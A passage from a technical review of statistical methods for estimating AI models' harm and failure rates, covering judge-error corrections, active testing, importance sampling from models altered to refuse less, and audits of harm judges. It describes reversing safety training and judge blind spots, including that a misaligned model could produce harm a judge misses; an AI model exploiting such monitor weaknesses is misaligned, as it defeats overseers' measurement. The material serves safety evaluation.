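Chen and colleagues compared several estimators on 2,000 simulated cases, with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and true rates from 10% to 90%. One, an efficient estimator, replaces each judge label with the share of cases with that label that people marked positive, then uses the labelled sample to correct the average. This estimator and tuned prediction-powered inference gave nearly identical intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain prediction-powered inference.

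Rogan–Gladen did much worse. With a poor judge (sensitivity and specificity both 0.6), its intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient estimator's, so they contained the true rate more often than necessary. With only 20 labels, its average estimate was also noticeably off. If about three of the 20 cases are positive, the estimated sensitivity is typically wrong by 0.3, and the formula divides by a number that includes this error.

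The two best methods no longer perform equally well when the judge gives ratings. In another simulation, the judge sorted cases into three levels, and the true quality of the top level was far above that of the other two. Tuned prediction-powered inference still gave valid intervals, but an estimator that learned the average quality at each level gave narrower ones.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

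Chatbot Arena is a website where people read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues used its votes as reference labels for six older models, whose true win rates ranged from 21% to 85%. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge. They calibrated the judge on a random 10% of the labelled pairs, estimated win rates on the other 90%, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

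Removing bias did not always improve the ranking of the models. The table shows how often each estimate put all six in the right order.

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores ranked the models well, and correcting them with few labels added more error from noise than it removed by reducing bias. With 40% of the pairs labelled, the corrected scores ranked the models better than the raw scores, but partly because the raw scores then came from a smaller test set. Raw scores from 90% of the pairs still ranked the models better than the corrected scores did with 40% labelled.

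Lee and colleagues also asked whether counting wins directly from the same number of human labels would have estimated the win rates just as well. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before Rogan–Gladen can have lower variance than the direct count at any true rate. In comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, one of the weaker models, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough for the correction to have lower variance, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Whether the correction saves labels therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

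Chen and colleagues used newer votes, which compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The true win rates were 52%, 50% and 45%, and a 10% calibration sample contained only 41 to 49 labels. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, they drew 1,000 random splits for each comparison and calculated 90% intervals:

- The raw judge's intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of judge and comparison.
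- Rogan–Gladen's always did, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing.
- Plain prediction-powered inference gave widths of 35 to 44 points.
- The tuned and efficient versions gave 27 to 30 points and contained the true rate about as often as intended.

Even the best of these results shows little benefit from the judge. With 41 to 49 human labels alone, the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. In theory, the judge should narrow that interval by 1% to 10%, given how weakly these judges' labels agreed with the human labels.

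### Judge errors that depend on the model being judged

Lee and colleagues used their simulated judge to test whether Rogan–Gladen can reuse labels when the true rate changes, again with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. They fixed the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varied that of the calibration answers from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, but plain prediction-powered inference was biased. Its formula gives an average estimate of 40% when the calibration accuracy is 25%, and 60% when it is 75%.

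The simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, as Rogan–Gladen assumes. Evidence suggests that real judges' error rates may differ between sets.

In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini's Youden's J was 0.43 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 when it was Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2's J was 0.46 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 for each of the others. Chance could explain much of these large differences, because each figure comes from fewer than 50 labels and has a standard error of about 0.14. GPT-5.2's measured error rates for the Gemini 2.5 Pro comparison were clearly off, since they imply that it overstated Claude's win rate by about nine points, yet its raw intervals, which reached only about four points either way, nearly always contained the true rate.

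*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* provides stronger evidence, starting with simulations in which one model is truly five points more accurate than another and the evaluator uses one model's calibration labels for both. When J was 0.3 for the first model, the error grew steadily as the judge became better at assessing the second. When the two values of J differed by 0.3, the Rogan–Gladen comparison had more bias than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which used labels from each model, stayed close to its intended coverage.

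The study then uses MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions with written reasoning. The judges read the reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key, so disagreement between human labelers doesn't affect them. The study used a third of the questions in each subject for calibration, which was 239 of 717 in biology. The results below are for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge.

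| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.652 | 0.605 | |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Raw judged accuracy | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |
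| Tuned prediction-powered inference, own labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

Gemma is the better model, but the comparison with shared calibration puts it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The wrong sign came from the judge, which passed nearly all of Qwen's correct answers and rejected a quarter of Gemma's. Shared calibration could not repair this. It subtracts the same false positive rate from both raw scores, so that term cancels in the difference, and then divides both by the same J:

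estimated lead = raw lead / J = −12.7 / 0.38 ≈ −33 points

Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign. The division made the raw error 2.6 times larger, and an evaluator who trusted the interval would have been confident in the wrong answer.

The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, shows the same pattern. It passed 97.5% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, even though the judge and Gemma 3 belong to the same model family. Since two judges from different developers make the same mistake, the cause is probably how Gemma 3 writes its reasoning.

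Separate calibration for each model helped only partly. It moved the Rogan–Gladen estimate close to zero, but it needed twice as many labels and gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference got the sign right with no more labels than shared calibration, but its interval, from +6 to +24, excluded the true lead of 4.8 points on the test questions. With J this low, the method relies mainly on the labelled questions, where the published figures suggest that Gemma led by about 13 points. All the results come from one random split, so an unlucky draw may explain much of the error.

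The study recommends comparing J between models before sharing calibration. In biology, this check would have stopped the evaluator from sharing it, because J clearly differed between the models for both judges. In maths, the check would not have stopped the evaluator, because the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The models were almost equal in maths, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, but shared calibration put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

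J can also hide the error rate that matters most for rare harms. In engineering, Mistral Large wrongly passed 36% of Gemma's incorrect answers and 20% of Qwen's, a difference well beyond chance. Its sensitivity differed in the opposite direction, so the two values of J were fairly close, at 0.34 and 0.45, and their interval again included zero. Suppose almost none of Gemma's answers had been correct. Calibrating on Qwen would then have given an accuracy of

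(0.36 − 0.20) / 0.45 ≈ 36%

An evaluator who measures rare harms should therefore compare false positive rates directly, and not rely on J alone.

A comparison can also be accurate by luck. In law, Mistral Large estimated the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, more than double the true 33% and 31%. It overestimated both by nearly the same amount, so the raw lead of 2.5 points almost matched the true lead of 2.6.

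### Choosing which answers to label

These experiments all used calibration labels chosen at random or by true label. Berrada and colleagues instead used a surrogate model to choose which items to label, then reweighted the results. They evaluated language models on five classification tasks, including identifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting hate speech. The surrogate was another language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. It estimated the target model's loss on each item, and items with a higher expected loss were more likely to be labelled.

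They estimated average log loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the correct label. Unlike a failure rate, log loss can count a confident mistake many times more than a hesitant one.

Across four tasks, several target models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32% compared with random labelling. Because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, this is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for choosing items to test a target with 70 billion. It could choose items without seeing the target's predictions, so the target only had to be run on the items that would be labelled. On MMLU, a harder test of general knowledge, the savings were smaller and disappeared for the strongest target.

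They also tried using the surrogate to supply the missing labels, as engineers do when they count failures on the surrogate. This worked well only for hate speech with the larger model. In the other cases it did significantly worse than using the surrogate only to choose items. The engineering theory predicts these worse results when the surrogate is crude.

Active testing did worse than random labelling in one combination, where the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues examined the 136 reviews, from a pool of 10,000, where the target had given the listed label less than about a 5% chance. Two-thirds of those labels were wrong. With all 136 reviews removed, active testing no longer did worse than random labelling.

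The weights probably explain the failure. A strong surrogate confidently predicts that the target will classify a mislabelled review correctly, so the review has a tiny chance of selection and a very large weight, which multiplies the huge loss from the wrong label. The smaller surrogate was less confident and did not fail. About 90 wrong labels in 10,000 were enough to cause the failure, and a harm rate of 0.1% would mean only ten harmful outputs in a pool that size.

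An evaluator who runs active testing only once has to estimate its error by resampling. Berrada and colleagues report in one place that their nominal 95% intervals for that error have 88% coverage, and in another that coverage is about 94% for most runs with at least 100 labels.

### A kriging model of AI failures

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, the statistical model behind the engineers' kriging surrogate, to predict whether a language model will fail each question in a benchmark. Engineers train kriging on the geometry and loads of a structure, but the best-performing version in *ProEval* learns from other models' results on the same questions. If models tend to fail two questions together, a failure on one raises the predicted chance of failure on the other.

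The method works as follows:

1. Train the Gaussian process on past results from similar models.
2. Choose the question whose result would most reduce the uncertainty in the overall failure rate.
3. Run the new model on that question, record whether it fails, and update the predictions.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then average the predictions over the whole benchmark.

Step 4 relies on the surrogate's predictions, with no correction afterwards, as in the engineers' active learning.

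It performed very well when the past results were relevant. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and results on 1% of each benchmark, the estimate was off by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points on eight of nine benchmarks and by 6.7 on the ninth. Random sampling was off by 4 to 11 points. Four importance-sampling baselines were off by 2 to 15, and on two benchmarks all four did worse than random sampling. With so few labels, the weights are very noisy, and a biased estimate with little noise can easily be more accurate. On four benchmarks studied more closely, the baselines needed 8 to 65 times as many labels to get within one point.

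Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased when averaged over a population of models, treating the new model as a random draw from the same population as the source models. Importance sampling, by contrast, is unbiased for the particular model under test, however unusual that model is. Huang and colleagues' proof also assumes far more source models than labels, but their experiments used 16 models in total.

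The error increased by up to 100 times when the target model was unusual and failed on different questions from the source models. To reduce this risk, the method groups models with similar results on other benchmarks, and it gives no estimate if the target's group has fewer than three models. When no other model had been tested on the benchmark, a version based on the wording of the questions beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks. On one of the other three, a set of conversations with human safety ratings, its error was 26 points, compared with 10 for random sampling. A new model with a new kind of harmful behaviour would be the hardest case, since past results would contain little evidence of that behaviour.

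### The rates these experiments tested

The lowest failure rates in these benchmarks were probably around 4% or 5%. On SVAMP, a set of maths word problems, several quite different methods had the same error of 4.1 points, including an importance-sampling baseline whose five runs did not vary. Methods that estimated zero failures would all have this error if the true rate were 4.1%. The same reasoning gives 5.4% for ToxicChat, where a failure means that the model, acting as a safety classifier, disagreed with the human label.

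| Experiment | Labels | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, simulation | 200 | 0, then 5% to 100% |
| Lee and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 10% of pairs | 21% to 85% |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | 20 to 200 | 10% to 90% |
| Chen and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 41 to 49 | 45% to 52% |
| *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, biology, maths and law | 239 to 430 per model | 31% to 77% |
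| Berrada and colleagues | Up to 400 | Average loss, not a rate |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% of each benchmark | From about 4%, inferred |

None of these experiments tests a correction at a rate above zero and below 1%. Their measures of success would also be too weak at such rates. If the true rate in Lee and colleagues' main simulation were 0.1%, a typical 95% interval would run from zero to about 14%. It would count as a success because it contains the true rate, even though it also includes rates more than a hundred times as high. A target error of one percentage point is also too loose, because an evaluator could meet it at a true rate of 0.1% by always reporting zero. A useful test at these rates would have to measure error relative to the true rate, and would need enough reference labels to establish that rate.

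## Experiments that sample rare language-model outputs

Other experiments measure rates far below 1%. Most sample answers from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweight them. A learned judge or an automatic test usually decides which answers count as failures, so these experiments test the sampling method but not whether the answers are classified correctly.

### Drawing answers from an altered model

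A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers can alter the model so that it refuses less often, for example by shifting its internal signals or reversing part of its safety training. The altered model is the proposal, and the weight of an answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

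Suppose a harmful answer has three tokens. The altered model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the original gives them 0.001, 0.6 and 0.9. The altered model writes this answer with probability 0.36 and the original with probability 0.00054, so the weight is 0.00054/0.36 = 0.0015. Nearly all the difference comes from the first token, where the original model normally begins a refusal.

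Angell and colleagues applied the method to five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 313 harmful queries that were not worded to evade the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each query 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the queries produced at least one answer that the judge classified as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

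They then drew 1,000 answers per query from an altered version of each model and compared the weighted estimates with the plain counts from 10,000 answers. Most estimates agreed closely. Overall, they report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Plain sampling with 500 answers would miss a harm that rare about 95% of the time.

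The evidence is weaker at one in 10,000 than at one in 1,000, because the plain counts are imprecise and the comparison leaves out queries with a count of zero. A query whose true probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000 enters the comparison only if a harmful answer happens to appear. The plain count is then at least ten times too high, so an accurate weighted estimate would look at least ten times too low. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the plain counts are unreliable for the rarest harms.

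Altering the model more strongly produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the ones the original model would write, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues tried many settings on a tenth of the queries and used the one whose answers best matched the harmful answers expected from the original. In their tests, that setting had a lower error than the other strengths they tried.

### From one query to many

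A harm rate depends on what people ask as well as on the probability of a harmful answer to each query. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for one of its paraphrases.

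The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but plain sampling confirmed that wording matters. In a subset of 100 queries, Llama-3.1-8B answered each prompt 100 times and gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most τ, then

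chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of queries have a probability of harm above one in ten, there is a 63% chance that 100 new queries will include at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the paraphrased queries, and the predictions were accurate on the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, since they split the set at random and paraphrases of the same query could be in both parts. A company's users would also ask about things that the test queries don't cover.

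### The judge's errors remain

As noted earlier, the estimate is unbiased only for the probability that the judge calls an answer harmful, and the weight formula shows why. Write p(x) for the original model's probability of answer x, q(x) for the altered model's, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. Averaging the weighted verdicts over draws from the altered model gives

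sum over all answers of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) = sum over all answers of p(x) × h(x)

The right-hand side is the rate at which the judge flags the original model's answers. The weights cancel q(x) but leave h(x) unchanged, so they correct none of the judge's false positives or missed harms.

The judge from the earlier examples has a false positive rate of 0.5%, so for a query whose true probability of harm is 0.0001, the estimate would again be about 51 times the true value. A better proposal would only make it converge faster to that wrong value. Most of the original model's answers to these queries are refusals, and a judge may wrongly flag far fewer than 0.5% of those. But to keep the bias from false positives below 10%, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one harmless answer in 100,000.

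Repeated sampling makes even very rare false positives important. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of completely safe queries would produce at least one flag in 10,000 tries. The share for Olmo-3-7B was much lower, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of that model's harmless answers. It could make more mistakes on another model's answers.

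The weighted and plain estimates rely on the same judge, so their close agreement does not test the judge. Angell and colleagues name judge error as a limitation and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge misses. Human labels on a random sample of the drawn answers could correct the estimate in the ways described earlier, provided the evaluator keeps the importance weights.

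### Why weights become unstable over long texts

The weight of an answer is a product with one factor for each token, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10%. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 0.01 times the number of tokens. It approximately follows a bell curve, and the number of draws needed to estimate the average weight to within 10% is

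(e^variance − 1) / 0.01

This is about 170 draws for 100-token answers and 2.2 million for 1,000-token answers. At 1,000 tokens, a typical answer has less than 1% of the average weight, and a few very rare answers supply most of the total weight. A study that misses them will produce too low an estimate.

Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the altered model close to the original. One mixes the two models at each token, for example by weighting their next-token probabilities equally, which halves the typical difference between the proposal and the original. The other uses the altered model for the first part of an answer and the original for the rest, so each token after the switch contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight.

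| Length of answer | Altered model throughout | Half original at each token | Switch after 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 170 draws | 28 | 65 |
| 500 tokens | 15,000 | 250 | 65 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.2 million | 1,100 | 65 |

The drawback of both techniques is that the proposal misbehaves less often. Switching works best when the opening words determine whether the model will comply, and less well when harm develops late in a long answer.

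Engineers limit the weight by drawing a fixed share of whole answers from the original model. This limit holds however long the answer is. Mixing at each token gives no useful limit, because even with equal shares, where each factor is at most 2, 100 factors could multiply to 2¹⁰⁰.

Even with this limit, most studies will miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model almost never produces.

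### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

That problem occurred in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), in which Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz trained Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. Their altered model reverses and exaggerates the change that this training made to the token probabilities. They used a fixed rule or an executable test to identify failures.

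They calculated two estimates from the same batch of 1,024 answers. One is the usual weighted estimate. The other, which is their main method, extrapolates from the altered model on the assumption that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line as the alteration is reduced:

estimated rate = failure rate in altered model × e^(−slope × distance)

The slope can be estimated from the token probabilities of the observed failures, so one batch is enough. In the introductory example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at a distance of 5.5 from the secure model. If the slope were 1.5, the estimated rate would be about 0.00003, and a 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.3.

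Across 41 targets, each a combination of a coding task and a model version, 37 of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. Reweighting also worked well on the 29 targets that involved a single short expression. The most accurate method, which chose its proposal using a labelled pilot study, was typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation. It needed about four times as many labels, but the total number of sampled answers was similar because extrapolation used an unlabelled search to decide where to sample. Extrapolation's saving in labels therefore matters most when labels are expensive.

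The other 12 targets were complete functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows six of these functions, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means exact agreement. "Failures covered" is the share of failures in the direct count whose code also appeared among the altered models' failures.

| Task | Direct count | Failures covered | Extrapolated | Weighted, same batch | Weighted, proposal from pilot |
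|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption starting value, after training | 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Loading a data file, step 8 | 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Loading a data file, step 9 | 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Checking a login token | 0.0011 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| Encryption starting value, earlier in training | 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Size of a signature key | 0.00009 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

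In the first row, the weighted estimate from the same batch is 77 times too low. The top of its 95% interval is only 2% of the direct count, because resampling cannot add failures that the batch lacks. In the second row, one rare failure appeared and its very large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. The mast's ice falls caused the same errors. The altered model gives every answer a positive probability, but the important failures are too unlikely to appear in a batch of this size.

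When the altered models reproduced nearly all the failures, weighting was more accurate than extrapolation. An evaluator can't use this to choose between the two methods, because measuring the share of failures reproduced requires the large direct count that weighting is meant to avoid.

Another test moved the proposal progressively further from the original model. At one setting, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, but a single answer contributed 99.1% of one estimate. At the next setting, that answer did not appear, and the same estimate was 283 times too low. The median error at that setting was still only a factor of 1.33, so a small median error does not rule out a very large error in an individual estimate.

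The data-file task also shows that an executable test can be wrong. The test was meant to catch code that loads a file in a way that could run hidden commands. Every failure in the two direct counts used the safe loading function but failed the test because it did not handle one kind of error. The training had targeted the choice of loading function, and reversing that training mainly brings back unsafe loading. The extrapolation in the second row therefore probably reflects a different kind of failure from the direct count, and their close agreement may be partly luck.

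### Sampling from the original model in stages

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model altogether. Their method resembles subset simulation, because it reaches a rare outcome through a series of less rare steps:

1. Start many answers with the original model, giving each an equal weight.
2. Pause after a few tokens and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to become harmful.
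3. Copy answers in small, promising groups and drop some from large ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.
4. Continue writing, repeat steps 2 and 3, and add up the weights of the finished answers that count as harmful.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look likely to become harmful. Their total weight is 0.01, so if the method copies them until there are 500, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If five of the copies become harmful and no other answer does, the estimated harm rate is 0.0001. This estimate is unbiased even if the grouping predicts harm badly, because the original model writes every token and the copying preserves the total weight.

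In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 0.0000124. Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The best setting shown in their main comparison gave an average estimate of 0.0000129 with a standard deviation of 0.00002. Plain Monte Carlo would need about twice as many samples to be as precise, but the typical error of a single run was still larger than the probability being estimated.

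In the same test, Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 0.000037, compared with about 0.000029 expected for plain Monte Carlo. It was therefore less precise than plain sampling on this prompt, although a standard deviation from 40 runs with occasional huge weights is itself uncertain. Liu and colleagues' weighted-ensemble method also did worse than plain sampling when it grouped partial answers only by toxicity score, which carries little information early in a story. Their better versions grouped early text by the model's internal signals.

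Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened the definition by lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029, and reused the answers they already had. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low because its proposal favoured the original kind of harm. The weighted-ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. In both cases a learned classifier decided what was toxic, so its errors remained in the estimates.

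In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They score difficulty with a formula based on word and sentence lengths, so they need no judge. Their proposal distribution multiplies the original probability of a text by an exponential function of its score. They sample from it with a random walk that repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result.

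The original probability cancels out of the weight, so the weight depends only on the score and does not become less stable as the text gets longer. The estimates do, however, require a long enough random walk. The method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens. But doubling the length of the walk changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

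The hardest texts to read were mostly nonsense, such as a name with the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The formula was exact, but it counted long strings of letters as difficult words. Dorman and colleagues also suggest steering the sampling with a score that takes little compute when the score of interest takes a lot, as engineers do with a surrogate, but they did not test this.

### Estimates of zero

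A method that finds no failures estimates their probability as zero, and researchers have to decide how bad that error is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that always output the most likely next token, so only the input was random. They estimated how often a random input makes the model output a particular token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For reference, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, which produce only about four occurrences of the rarest events.

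Importance sampling over inputs was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal signals, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton say importance sampling will probably fail when inputs that trigger the output are hard to find. They are interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find such an input. Their measure of error was infinite for an estimate of zero. Before scoring the methods, they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, but an evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice.

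Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest events. They propose a measure of error that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the error is

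integral from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the result finite when p is zero. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low counts about as much as one ten times too high. With α = 2, which gives a measure close to Wu and Hilton's, the low estimate counts nearly five times as much as the high one.

This choice changed which method ranked best. With equal penalties, a new method that simulates the model's internal signals in stages did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods did better because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might prefer overestimates.

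### Problems with answers that can be checked

The closest match to reliability analysis is *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which varies the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. "Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time. A program can calculate the correct answer to every version, so there is no judge. The distribution of inputs is known exactly because every version is equally likely. Each version depends on only a few choices, so the weights do not multiply over hundreds of tokens.

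The models' mistakes were far from random. In a problem about juggling, one model made 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. In an example with 84 golf balls, it answered 12 instead of 24. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues also used to choose their altered model, to find such patterns:

1. Draw versions of the problem at random and record which ones the model gets wrong.
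2. Make the names and numbers that appear in the failures more likely, using weights to undo any earlier favouring.
3. Draw again from the new distribution, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix in a fixed share of the original distribution and calculate the weighted failure rate.

The last step applies to whole problems, so it limits every weight. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling to get an equally narrow interval. Most savings were between one and five times, and it saved almost no runs when failures were spread over many inputs.

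Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals by repeating each study 100 times and reported savings only for settings where 98 to 100 of the intervals contained the reference rate. This shows that the method can give valid intervals, but an evaluator without a reference rate could not use this check to exclude settings where the intervals are unreliable.

Most of the measured failure rates were well above the one in 100,000 in the paper's title. On one problem, the three models failed between 0.025% and 0.061% of the time. The worst failed more than twice as often as the best, but all three would look equally good on an ordinary test of 1,000 questions.

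Here, a model failed when the most common of its several answers was wrong. Taking the most common answer removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly, which are easier to target. The 156-fold saving came with a vote among 16 answers. With eight answers, the same model's saving was less than threefold, and with four it almost disappeared. Chatbot users normally see a single answer, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective in that case.

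## How often harm judges disagree with people

Some of the rare-event experiments accepted a learned judge's verdict, and the effect on their results depends on the judge's error rates. Several groups compared harm judges with human labels in 2025 and 2026. Many report only accuracy or overall agreement, which isn't enough to calculate the bias in a low harm rate, but a few give enough detail to calculate sensitivity and the false positive rate.

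### Error rates in recent audits

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four openly available judges on 100 responses, half of which a majority of three people labelled harmful. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The labellers did not know which model had produced a response or how the judge had labelled it. Two safety experts labelled 270 responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025).

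| Audit | Judge | Responses | Share harmful | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | WildGuard | 100 | 50% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Eiras and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 100 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Eiras and colleagues | ShieldGemma | 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| *SARSteer* | Language model | 500 | 37% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
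| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Language model | 270 | About 72% | About 0.87 | About 0.13 |

The last row differs from the published false positive rate of 3.7% and false negative rate of 9.6%, which were calculated by dividing 10 and 26 mistakes by all 270 responses. Together with the judge's precision of 94.4%, these counts imply about 194 harmful responses and 76 harmless ones, so the false positive rate among harmless responses is 10 out of 76, or 13%. Using 3.7% in the flagged-rate equation would underestimate the false alarms by a factor of more than three.

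A high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement about which responses are harmful. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two judges labelled the same 400 responses and agreed on 90.25% of them. Llama Guard flagged 62 as harmful, but the other judge passed 26 of those, or 42%. Overall agreement was high because both judges passed 325 responses. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate.

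The audits are also small. WildGuard's false positive rate of 12% comes from six mistakes on 50 harmless responses, and its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 24%.

### What these errors do to a low harm rate

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest false positive rate. The benchmark measures how often eight models produce harmful content with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. An ensemble of language models judges the responses. On 859 human-labelled responses, the ensemble missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful.

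The next table puts the error rates of this ensemble and of the judge in *SARSteer* into the flagged-rate equation.

| True harm rate | *SARSteer* judge: flagged | Precision | MLCommons ensemble: flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.2% | 44% | 42.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 14.5% | 7% | 38.4% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.7% | 37.9% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 13.7% | | 37.9% | |

The flagged rate becomes uninformative while harm is still far from rare. The *SARSteer* judge's false positive rate comes from 314 harmless responses, so it is uncertain by about 3.8 percentage points either way. A true harm rate of 4.5% raises the flagged rate by the same amount, so below 4.5% an evaluator with only this audit could not tell from the flagged rate whether the model produced any harm. For the MLCommons ensemble, the threshold is at least 7%. It would be higher if many of the 859 responses were harmful, because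 fewer safe ones would be left to measure the false positive rate.

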